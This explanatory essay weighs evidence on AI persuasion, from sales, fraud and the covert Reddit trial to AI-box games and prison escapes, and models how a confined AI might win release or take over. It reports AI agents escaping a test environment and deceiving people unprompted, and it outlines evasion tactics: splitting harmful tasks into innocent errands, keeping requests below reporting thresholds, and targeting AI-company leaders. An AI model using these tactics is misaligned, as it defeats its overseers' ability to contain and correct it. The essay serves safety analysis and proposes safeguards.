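Human persuaders also have trouble getting people to talk to them. In the doorstep trial on prejudice, only 0.7% of the voters the researchers wrote to took part. The reply rate therefore doesn't show that people are especially unwilling to talk to AI.

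Some voters start the conversation themselves, though. After Britain's 2024 general election, researchers at AISI estimated from a survey that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up something relevant to their vote. A company could influence these people without texting them, by changing what its chatbot tells them. A slight bias in which facts the chatbot mentions would be much harder to notice than a clumsy change. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

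### Sales and debt collection

Businesses have run some of the few proper field experiments, because they can count what people buy or repay. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues published a trial with more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese lender, some of whom got a sales call from a chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as the company's proficient salespeople and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start, sales fell by about 80%, as customers cut the call short. In the paid trials, labelling a message as AI-generated made no clear difference, but those readers had to finish the message, while the lender's customers could hang up.

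Debt collectors ask more of people. James Choi and colleagues studied calls to borrowers in China who were behind on their payments, and reported in 2025 that AI callers collected substantially less money than human callers did. When humans took over after six days, the borrowers first called by the AI had still repaid slightly less a year later. The researchers suggest that a promise made to a machine feels less binding. The calling systems in both studies were much simpler than current AI, so today's models might handle the conversation better, but it is less clear that they would make people feel more obliged to keep their word.

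### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have strong motives and few scruples, and some of them use ChatGPT. In its first report on such operations, in May 2024, OpenAI rated five of them on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a government response or a call to violence. None scored above 2. Tadepalli notes that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

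OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two cases from October 2026 that went further. Antoniuk (2026) summarises the findings in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

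The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran or reran nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

In both cases the operators got attention through somebody who already had an audience, such as an editor. OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. An official denial shows that a claim reached people, but not that they believed it.

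OpenAI's reports are also a biased sample. They cover only operators who used OpenAI's models and got caught, so they would miss a careful operator who ran a freely available model on private computers. In a 2025 academic study, Morgan Wack and colleagues reported that a Russian-linked site posing as an American news outlet published more articles, on a wider range of topics, once it began using AI. Survey participants found the newer articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

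### The covert trial on Reddit

The most direct test of AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part was on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even slightly, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there under invented identities.

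The researchers tried three approaches. The first gave the AI only the post. The second also gave it a guess at the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had made from the poster's earlier comments. The third used a model trained to imitate comments that had won deltas. According to the researchers' draft, the first approach won deltas about 17% of the time, the second 18% and the third 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users.

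The AI used false identities to get these results, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. When the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in April 2025, there was an outcry. The users had not consented, although the researchers had told the AI that they had given informed consent. The forum also banned undisclosed AI comments, and some of the people deceived had been discussing painful experiences. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible, but its advice was not binding. The university warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

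The trial shows that AI can win arguments with people who are not being paid and don't know they are in a study. But these people had asked for counter-arguments, so the AI did not face the usual obstacles of people who won't listen or are determined not to change their minds. A delta may also mark a very small change of mind. And the human average includes many people who quickly wrote a sentence or two, so ranking far above it is less impressive than beating a champion debater who has prepared for eight hours.

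Linch compares the result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated arguments written for the same forum and GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that official tests understate what AI can do. It may be, but a contractor's rating and a poster's delta measure different things. Linch argues more convincingly that a trial that allows lying is in that respect more realistic than an ethical one, because someone who used AI persuasion to do serious harm would lie too.

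### Fraud and impersonation

A swindler can use AI to write messages, fake a voice or face, or hold the whole conversation. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written messages on 101 volunteers, using emails with a link that a real attacker could have made harmful. An ordinary mass-market phishing email got 12% of people to click. Emails written by human experts who had researched the recipient got 54%, as did emails that an AI researched and wrote alone. The AI was no more persuasive than the experts, but it needed far less labour. In 2025 Heiding and Reuters sent chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. Both tests measured clicks, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than handing over money.

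Another team tested AI on the slow, friendly conversations that come before an investment fraud. For a week, 22 people chatted with both an AI and a human, and both chat partners eventually asked them to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% to agree and the human 18%. The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam organisations and found that language models were already widely used there. Twenty-two people are too few for a reliable estimate, but this is the closest test so far of whether AI could do the work that limits how many people a scammer can pursue.

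In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction and suspected it was fraudulent. The employee then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake, and sent the thieves about $25 million in 15 transfers. The thieves used AI for the impersonation, but it was the apparent authority of a boss that persuaded the employee, as in the restaurant calls. Checking with a second person through another channel would have stopped the fraud.

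For 2025, the FBI counted about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $900 million out of almost $21 billion reported in total. The true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell that a machine produced a message or voice, or lower, because some victims may find it less embarrassing to blame a deepfake. We also can't tell from these figures how many of the victims a human swindler would have fooled anyway.

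### Attachment, delusion and self-harm

Some people talk to an AI every day for months, so it has longer to influence them than it would in a paid trial. AISI ran a four-week trial with about 2,000 adults that varied how strongly an AI behaved as though it wanted a relationship with the user. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) summarises the institute's long-term studies. People came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less, a pattern that resembles addiction. Moderately relationship-seeking AI produced the strongest attachment.

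Users' attachment to an AI model can lead them to act. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. As far as anyone knows, they did so without encouragement from the model.

In rarer cases, people have come to believe things that are plainly false. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and became convinced that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the world's encryption. He asked more than fifty times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was. It urged him to warn government agencies, and he wrote to them. He finally described the idea to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

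Other cases ended in deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a character on the companion service Character.AI. His mother sued, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. Several families have sued OpenAI, including the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died at 16. His parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help.

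Several people have tried to work out how common such cases are.

| Who made the estimate | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent in a given week | 0.15% |
| Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, from a survey of his blog's readers, August 2025 | People who become psychotic in a given year with an AI playing some part | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
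| Anthropic researchers, January 2026 | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | About 1 in 1,300 |

OpenAI had 800 million weekly users at the time, so its percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures count ChatGPT users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with that many users will have many who are suicidal. Nobody has a control group of similar people who don't use chatbots. Alexander's estimate relies on what readers reported about people they knew, and the Anthropic researchers used an AI to classify the conversations.

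These cases support the weak reading, since some people did dangerous or drastic things after long conversations with a chatbot. They are poor evidence of what a deliberate persuader could achieve, because there is little sign that the AI was trying to produce those results. Companies train chatbots partly on what users approve of, and people tend to approve of agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o far too flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A chatbot like that will encourage both a user who thinks he is a genius and one who thinks his neighbours are spying on him. The delusions differ because they develop from each user's own ideas. A deliberate persuader would have to choose a belief and get different people to adopt it.

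If an AI's agreeableness alone could lead Brooks, a man with no psychiatric history, to write to government agencies, an AI that was trying to manipulate people might lead more of them further. It would still have trouble choosing whom to target, because nobody could have picked Brooks out in advance from hundreds of millions of users.

### Why is the effect smaller in ordinary life?

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder. Tadepalli similarly calls the trials "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and treat the AI as trustworthy by default. He argues that most of the effect would disappear without those advantages.

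Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, and so rates current AI as no more persuasive than the median professional, though with moderate uncertainty. But Linch thinks experiments may not show everything the models can do, for practical and ethical reasons.

Others think that the important uses of AI persuasion are still to come or have gone undetected. The Republican strategists have an interest in saying that their next attempt will go better, but campaigns did have only one election in which to learn. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI content rather than the persuasiveness of any one message. Detection is poor. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that a few months before the 2024 presidential election,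 four separate teams tracking AI content in politics had each found fewer than 100 examples, which it considers nowhere near representative of what was online.

The argument from unseen uses can explain any lack of evidence, so it needs independent support. Sales is a good place to look for it. A company that found an AI far better than its salespeople would have good reason to expand and no reason to hide the results from its shareholders. Strong evidence from sales would be more convincing than another trial with paid participants, and its absence so far supports the sceptics.

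Inattention explains the political results well, since voters can ignore a chatbot's texts. It doesn't explain why the Chinese borrowers who answered an AI's phone call still paid less. They seem to have done so because the AI was asking for something costly and had no standing to ask for it. Inattention also doesn't protect people who choose to talk to an AI or whose job is to read what it writes, such as engineers testing it.

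## Could an AI talk its operators into releasing it?

Suppose one of those engineers is testing an AI on a sealed machine. The AI can only exchange text with her, but she could connect the machine to the internet. The AI has a goal it could pursue better from outside, and it has found no software flaw that would let it out, so it needs her to release it.

People who discuss AI risk call confining an AI "boxing". LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* divides the problem into two questions: whether the box can stop the AI from acting on the world directly, and whether it can stop the AI from convincing someone to release it. A stronger box doesn't help with the second if the person who talks to the AI can also release it. Preventing the AI from communicating isn't much of a solution either, because the company running it hopes to use its answers, so someone has to read them and sometimes do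 what they recommend.

### The rules of the game

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list that he had twice played a confined AI and that both gatekeepers had let him out. By his account, each gatekeeper had said beforehand that he couldn't imagine any words that would persuade him. Yudkowsky had promised one of them $10 and the other $20 if they held out.

In those two games, the players agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set of rules, which later players adapted. The AI player may use only text. Within the story, the AI can lie, threaten, or promise the gatekeeper anything, but the player can't offer real money or arrange real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count.

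The AI player also doesn't win by getting something that a real AI could use to escape, such as a restricted internet connection. This makes the game harder than a real escape. In one game, the gatekeeper gave the AI the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and let it release nanobots into the atmosphere, but the AI player still lost after two hours and twenty minutes.

Other rules make the gatekeeper's job harder than a real operator's. Gatekeepers may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but they have to keep talking until the time is up. They can't consult a friend. If they ask for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. If they test a cancer cure the AI offers, the AI player decides whether it works. These rules remove the defences that worked against the hoax caller and the swindlers, whose victims were safest when they stopped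 to check with someone else.

The players reveal only who won. Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for it, while people who don't know what happened would find it harder to convince themselves they are safe. He also called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### The known games

After the first two games, people began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. As he tells it in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he won the first of these, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing.

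Others have since played the AI. Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and later played several more games. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) described a game instead of keeping it secret. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described giving in to a housemate called Ra in a game the two played by typing from separate rooms.

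| When | Who played the AI | Gatekeeper | Known stakes | What the gatekeeper did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Gatekeeper gets $10 for refusing | Let the AI out |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Gatekeeper gets $20 for refusing | Let the AI out |
| About 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | – | Many let the AI out, but not all |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars for releasing | Let the AI out |
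| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | As above | Refused |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | As above | Refused |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | A LessWrong user | – | Refused |
| By September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | – | Refused |
| By September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | – | Let the AI out |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Gatekeeper pays $300 to play, $750 for releasing | Refused |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | As above | Refused |
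| 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | – | Let the AI out |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Another player | – | Let the AI out |
| By 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Let the AI out |

Yudkowsky won three of his five games as the AI. Tuxedage's reported record of three wins and three losses seems to include one win as gatekeeper, so Tuxedage apparently won two of five as the AI.

### What the wins are worth

These players had no superhuman abilities and usually had only a few hours. Some of their opponents had been sure they would refuse, and Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability. If an ordinary person can sometimes win, an AI that was smarter, knew more and had months should win more often. The games also give some support to Yudkowsky's point that being unable to imagine the winning argument doesn't protect people from it.

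The people playing the AI could be just as overconfident. Before the two games against paying gatekeepers, Tuxedage estimated a 90% chance of winning the first and an 85% chance of winning the second. The gatekeepers, Alexei and an anonymous player, put Tuxedage's chances at 2% and less than 1%. Tuxedage lost both games. The conversations still impressed the gatekeepers, who afterwards thought Tuxedage would beat the average person 80% and 90% of the time.

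There are too few games to work out a reliable success rate. The AI won five of the ten that Yudkowsky and Tuxedage played. Even if those ten were a random sample, that score would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. They are far from random, because the gatekeepers volunteered, several of them out of curiosity about how anyone could lose. Easy gatekeeper wins may also go unreported because they leave little to write about. Under Datawitch's post, one reader who had won as gatekeeper wondered how many others had never reported it, and another mentioned an easy win in about 2015. Tuxedage said in 2013 that AI wins were definitely the exception.

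As believers reply, one genuine release is enough to refute the claim that a determined person can always say no, which is the claim Yudkowsky set out to test. It doesn't show that most operators would give in, or that a better player would persuade the ones who refused. According to the critical wiki article *AI-box experiment*, Russell Wallace said he had seriously considered whether to release the AI, "but at no point was I on the verge of doing it". Corwin's series would be more informative, because he picked the gatekeepers, but LessWrong's summary gives no exact score.

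### Nothing was really in the box

Gatekeepers know that no AI will escape if they type the phrase, and they may also want to see something interesting happen. Shulman, who released Yudkowsky despite the large bet, later wrote that he had intended not to care about the money because he wanted to see the methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone who had a real reason to win. Yudkowsky's record is consistent with that view, since he won both of the cheap games and only one of the three expensive ones. But with only five games, this could easily be luck, because even if the stakes made no difference, both losses would fall among the three expensive games 3 times in 10.

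A large bet can also make the game less realistic. A real operator who believed that releasing the AI would save millions of lives might well release it, but a gatekeeper who believed this within the story would still have a reason to refuse, to avoid losing $5,000. A real AI could also offer cures that worked, which a person playing the AI can't do.

So people are probably too careless in games without money at stake, though money may make them too stubborn. An operator who had heard the warnings would be risking their job and, on the pessimists' view, everyone's life, which seems closer to the games with money. In five of the known games, the gatekeeper stood to lose at least several hundred dollars by releasing the AI, and four of the five refused.

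### The duty to keep talking

A real operator could log off, go home and talk to her colleagues. The game's rules forbid this for two hours, and the extra time may matter a great deal. Leaving on time seems to be a good defence. Datawitch could have stopped after two hours and won, but carried on and gave in after about four. Alexei had to leave soon after the agreed time, and Tuxedage thought a longer game might have ended differently.

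The usual answer is that the operator has to come back the next morning. The game's two hours of forced attention are demanding, but they are very little compared with a year in a job, and Datawitch pointed out that someone guarding a real AI might face it for eight hours every day. A gatekeeper gets one exhausting session with no way out, whereas an operator has many sessions with time to recover in between. An AI with a year could build up trust as the romance swindlers do, but an operator who knew all along that it was trying to get out would be more like the prisoners in Korea, who knew that their captors were enemies.

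SoundLogic's case shows why time to think matters. After reflecting on the game, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to let Tuxedage out, and described having gone through something like a phase of wanting to release the AI, which lasted quite a while. A real gatekeeper who regretted the decision only after the release would be too late, but a night's sleep and a conversation with a colleague might have ended the phase before any harm was done.

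### Can anyone trust the reports?

After Yudkowsky announced the game, a member of the mailing list asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on the rules and has to announce the release. These rules protect the gatekeeper from a cheating opponent, but they don't help if the gatekeeper also wants the AI to win. Many of the players believed that powerful AI was dangerous and that other people took the danger too lightly. A gatekeeper who believed this might give in, or pretend to, in order to persuade others of the danger.

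Some evidence suggests that the wins were not faked. Yudkowsky probably would not have risked two public defeats if he could win only by arrangement. Shulman still thought boxing was useful after he had let the AI out, so he had no obvious wish to discredit it. Other people read the logs of some of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Fraud is therefore unlikely to explain all the wins. It is harder to rule out that a gatekeeper gave in sincerely, but for a reason that would not persuade someone guarding a real AI.

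Publishing the transcripts would settle much of this, but it would also change how people play. Datawitch had said things in the conversation that were too private to post, and thought it would have gone differently with an audience. Gatekeepers who expected the public to read the log would also try harder not to look foolish. One reader suggested a way to answer the most important doubts while keeping the conversation private: a trusted third party could read the log and report only whether a real bribe, or a wish to publicise AI risk, had decided the result.

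When pinkgothic described a game openly, one reader replied that they would never do what the gatekeeper did if they were concerned the AI might be unfriendly. Yudkowsky had predicted this reaction. The same reader still thought the game showed very convincingly what would happen with a real confined AI.

### Gatekeepers in real prisons

Prisons avoid some of these problems, because inmates really want to get out and staff have a lot to lose by helping them. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread begun by Byzantine Laser, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample to the game. Plenty of prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way. Arenamontanus thought this was because a prisoner has to get past a whole system that punishes disloyal guards and checks their decisions.

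Escape rates broadly support this. Prisons in England and Wales hold more than 80,000 people, and in a typical year only a handful break out. But prisoners do win over individual employees. In 2013 federal prosecutors charged thirteen officers at Baltimore's city jail with helping a gang smuggle in drugs and phones. The gang's leader, an inmate named Tavon White, had fathered children with four of the officers.

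The best-documented escape of this kind was from the Clinton Correctional Facility in New York State in June 2015. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised the prison's tailor shop, had become attached to two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, and smuggled in hacksaw blades and other tools for them. An officer who accepted paintings from Matt also brought him frozen meat with tools hidden inside, but said he didn't know they were there. The men escaped by cutting through the cell walls and a steam pipe.

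New York's Inspector General reported in 2016 that negligence had helped the prisoners as much as Mitchell had. Officers at the gate had not searched employees' bags properly. Those on night duty had not made sure that the men were in their beds, though Sweat had been leaving his cell at night for months to work on the escape route. Winning over one employee was enough only because the prison's other safeguards had lapsed.

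Cases like these don't provide a success rate, because nobody seems to count how many employees prisoners try to win over. Surveys of sexual contact come closest to measuring how often staff break the rules. In a US government survey in 2011 and 2012, 2.4% of prisoners reported sexual contact with staff in the previous year. But staff have power over prisoners and are often the abusers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often prisoners manipulate them.

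Deceiving the staff can work better than winning them over. In March 2014 Neil Moore, a fraudster awaiting trial in London's Wandsworth prison, used a smuggled phone to send the prison a forged email ordering his release on bail. The staff let him go on the basis of that text alone, and nobody noticed for three days, until his solicitors came to see him. This would not count as a win under Yudkowsky's rules, because the staff did not know they were freeing someone who should have stayed inside. Far more prisoners are freed by mistakes that involve no deception. Prisons in England and Wales released 262 people in error in the year to March 2025.

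An obvious safeguard for a confined AI is to keep the people who talk to it away from the controls. One contributor to the forum thread noted that prison psychologists regularly talk to inmates but don't carry the keys to their cells. Byzantine Laser added that a guard at the front gate who has never met the prisoner has little reason to help. Requiring several people to approve a release works similarly, because persuading one of them wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have time to run them himself.

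Arenamontanus also pointed out a weakness in separating the roles. An AI may not need anyone to open the box if people outside run a program it wrote or build something it designed. The Clinton officer who delivered the meat had not decided to free anybody. Checking a long program written by an AI cleverer than the staff is much harder than checking a prisoner's parcel for hacksaw blades.

### How far the picture still fits

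The 2002 argument assumed that people who built a powerful AI would be afraid to let it out, but companies have mostly done the opposite. Datawitch says that OpenAI and Google gave their AI systems internet access within months of launch. Many systems now have millions of users and can write and run code, send emails and use other people's websites. These systems don't have to persuade a guard to let them reach the outside world.

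Persuasion is now one of several ways an AI could get out. SC Media UK reports that one AI agent escaped its test environment through a flaw in the Linux operating system, which required no one's consent. When an AI does need human help, the helper could be a customer, a contractor or a stranger online, so a careful operator is no protection if the AI can look for someone less careful. SC Media UK's *AI agent creates fake personas, plants malware during UK security test* describes a 2026 test in which an AI agent set out to deceive real people without being told to.

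Users can also put pressure on a company from outside. They had no access to the machines that ran GPT-4o, but their protests got OpenAI to restore it. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, was closer to the gatekeeper in the game, since talking to the model was part of his job. By his own account, he introduced it to a lawyer after it asked for one. But he couldn't release it. The rest of the company didn't take its side, and Google dismissed him.

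The old picture still fits best in the period before a company releases a new model, when employees test it, read what it writes and help decide whether it is safe enough for the public. One reader of Datawitch's post argued that many of these employees are overconfident in thinking they are too hard to fool to approve a dangerous model. They have better protection than a gatekeeper in the game, because they can compare notes, take time to decide and look at test results as well as conversations. But a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could mislead all of them at once without arguing for anything.

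Real operators also start from a different position than the gatekeeper in the game, whose only job is to refuse. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to sell it, and its engineers want to give the model more access because it does more of their work that way. A request to use one more server looks routine. The AI would rarely have to overcome a firm refusal, and might only have to avoid giving anyone a strong reason to refuse.

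## How persuasive would an AI need to be to do serious harm?

How persuasive an AI needs to be depends on whose help it needs. If any one of a million people will do, it can succeed even if almost all of them refuse. If it needs one particular engineer, or the approval of all three managers, it has to be far more persuasive. Nobody has measured how often people agree to seriously harmful requests, so the examples that follow use invented probabilities. They show what would make a disaster more likely, but can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

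### Any one helper among many people

Suppose an AI needs somebody to rent a server in their own name and run a program on it, and it doesn't care who. It asks n people, and each agrees with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one helper = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 0.1% chance of agreeing and the AI asks 1,000 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If it asks 10,000 people, at least one is almost certain to agree. An AI that is a tenth as likely to persuade each person needs to ask roughly ten times as many people to have the same chance of success.

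The result is the same whether everyone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing, or one person in a thousand is sure to agree and the rest never would, so average effects are a poor guide to this danger.

The helper also needs the right skills. If only one in ten willing people has them, p falls to 0.01% and the chance of finding a helper among 1,000 people falls to about 10%. The chance also depends on what the AI asks for. In the petition trials, AI persuaded about a quarter of the people who would not otherwise have signed, but signing required almost nothing of them. An AI could keep its requests small by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking errands, though it would then need several helpers.

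### One particular person

If only one engineer can connect the AI to the internet, the AI's chance of getting connected is its chance of persuading her. To have an even chance, it must be 500 times as likely to succeed as an AI that persuades one person in a thousand. If ten engineers had this access and each had an independent 5% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would give in would be about 40%. Companies therefore have a good reason to give few people this access.

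The AI can also keep trying the same person, but an engineer who refuses on Monday because she thinks the AI is dangerous will probably refuse on Tuesday for the same reason. If each day's conversation instead had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in 250 working days would be 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If only 30% of engineers would ever give in, the AI's chance of persuading a randomly chosen engineer could not exceed 30%, however long it tried. People who accept the middle reading think all or nearly all engineers would eventually give in.

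### Several people who must all agree

If three people must approve a release and an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each of them, the chance that all three agree is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. To have a 50% chance of persuading all three, the AI would need a 79% chance of persuading each one.

This calculation assumes that the approvers decide independently, but colleagues often share assumptions and hear the same arguments. If any argument that persuades one approver would persuade them all, the chance that all three agree is 20%, and the second and third approvers add no protection. In a less extreme case, the AI has a one in ten chance of finding an argument that has a 90% chance of persuading each approver. If it doesn't find one, each approver has a 12% chance of giving in. Each approver's overall chance of agreeing is still about 20%, but the chance that all three agree is about 7%.

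Approvers can also persuade one another. The AI might start with the person most likely to agree, who then tries to persuade the others. If this raised the second person's chance of agreeing to 40% and the third's to 60%, the chance that all three agree would be 4.8%, six times the figure for independent approvers. The AI could also tell each of them that the others had already agreed. A company can reduce these risks by having approvers decide separately, choosing people with different backgrounds and interests, and replacing anyone who begins to agree with the AI.

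### A shift in public opinion

In an election, the AI needs to persuade many people, but how many depends on how close the vote is. Suppose its candidate would lose by 52% to 48%. It must get slightly more than 2% of all voters to switch sides, and it can only win over opponents it actually talks to. If it reaches 13% of voters, about the share of the British electorate who looked up something relevant to their vote with a chatbot in 2024, the share of those opponents it must convert is:

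0.02 / (0.13 × 0.52) ≈ 0.30, or 30%

This is far beyond what campaigns normally achieve in a general election. If the gap were only 0.1 percentage points, the AI would need to convert 0.8% of the opponents it reached. An AI no better than an ordinary campaign could therefore decide a very close election, but so could other small influences such as the weather, and the AI usually can't arrange for the vote to be close.

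Rival persuaders may also cancel some of the effect. Changing opinions lastingly is harder still, since most of the AI's effect in the contest with human experts was gone after ten months. An AI would have to keep returning to the same people, which would give them more chances to notice what it was doing.

### Why reporting can matter more than reach

So far, we have assumed that refusals have no consequences for the AI. Now suppose that the AI approaches people one at a time, a share r of those who refuse report it, and the company shuts it down after the first report.

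Each person then agrees with probability p, or refuses and reports the AI with probability (1 − p)r. Otherwise they refuse and say nothing, and the AI moves on to someone else. Only an agreement or a report ends the campaign. With an unlimited supply of people, the chance that it ends in an agreement is therefore:

chance of succeeding before the first report = p / (p + (1 − p)r)

If an AI has a 0.1% chance of persuading each person it approaches, and each person it fails to persuade has a 5% chance of reporting it, its chance of persuading someone before it is reported is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or about 2%, even with no limit on the number of people it approaches. Without reporting, it would have a 63% chance of persuading at least one person out of 1,000.

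The chance falls so much because someone usually reports the AI early in the campaign. The campaign reaches about 20 people on average, and has less than a 1% chance of getting past the first hundred. Having a million users therefore helps the AI little more than having a hundred.

For an even chance, p must equal (1 − p)r, which makes p about 4.8%, so the AI would have to become 48 times as persuasive. Alternatively, it could make people less likely to report it. If only one refusal in a thousand led to a report, the original p of 0.1% would be enough. An AI might therefore gain more from making requests that people don't think are worth reporting than from finding better arguments.

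| What the AI needs | Success rate per person for an even chance |
|---|---|
| Any one of a million people, with no reporting | 0.00007% |
| Any one of 1,000 people, with no reporting | 0.07% |
| Any one person, when 5% of refusals are reported | 4.8% |
| Any one person, when half of refusals are reported | 33% |
| One particular person, in a single attempt | 50% |
| Three people who decide independently | 79% |

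An AI could avoid much of the risk that a report would stop it by approaching thousands of people at once. If one of them did something irreversible within minutes, the first report would come too late. Reports also help only if someone acts on them, and McDonald's failed to act on reports of the strip-search hoaxes.

An AI that runs on a company's computers has a disadvantage the hoax caller did not, because the company can record every conversation and use software to look for manipulation, even when the target has noticed nothing. After one report, the company can search all the other conversations for similar attempts. It may even catch a successful attempt before the helper has done any harm.

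### Would slightly superhuman persuasion be enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that an AI could take over with only modestly superhuman persuasive skill, because humans have taken over countries. The AI would back several ambitious people and give more help to those who made progress. Once one of them ruled a country, the AI could have that person build whatever it needed.

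The essay responds to a friend's objection that society adapts and pushes back when someone gains power, unlike a computer, which can be fine one minute and hacked the next. It points out that Lenin and Hitler overcame such resistance. It also argues against the idea that they were just lucky, since dictators seem to want power far more than most people do, so trying for it presumably helps. An AI could also fail for years while it waited for a crisis, as Lenin did.

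These examples are limited because they include only people who succeeded. Suppose one would-be dictator in 10,000 takes over a country. If the AI backed a hundred of them, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one succeeded. If its help made each one ten times as likely to succeed, that chance would still be only about 10%. Backing more people helps, but to have a good chance, the AI would have to back a great many or improve their odds enormously.

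Each of those people could also report the AI. Lenin could keep failing for years because he was in exile in Switzerland, where the tsar's police couldn't arrest him. But a company might shut down an AI on its servers after the AI's first failure. The essay's argument is much stronger for an AI that already has copies on computers its makers can't reach, since reports would no longer end the campaign.

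The essay also describes a quicker route, which is to win over the head of an AI company. It suggests that these leaders are unusually susceptible because they expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards something they helped create. The company's models write code that runs almost everywhere, so the AI could use them to spread spyware. If any one of five companies would be enough, and the AI had a 10% chance of persuading each leader, it would have a 41% chance of persuading at least one.

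A chief executive who ordered spyware would still need engineers to cooperate or fail to notice. But the AI could ask the executive for something much less alarming, such as an earlier release or access to more of the company's systems. Few employees would report that as manipulation, because companies make such decisions for ordinary commercial reasons.

Readers of the essay disagreed about what the AI would need besides words. One pointed out that the cult leader Charles Manson had also used drugs and power games. Another thought a likeable AI might not need to be very clever if it could get a handful of talented people to trust one another and work together for it. The same reader noted that young engineers, who would be among the most useful helpers, seem less likely than others to become attached to an AI.

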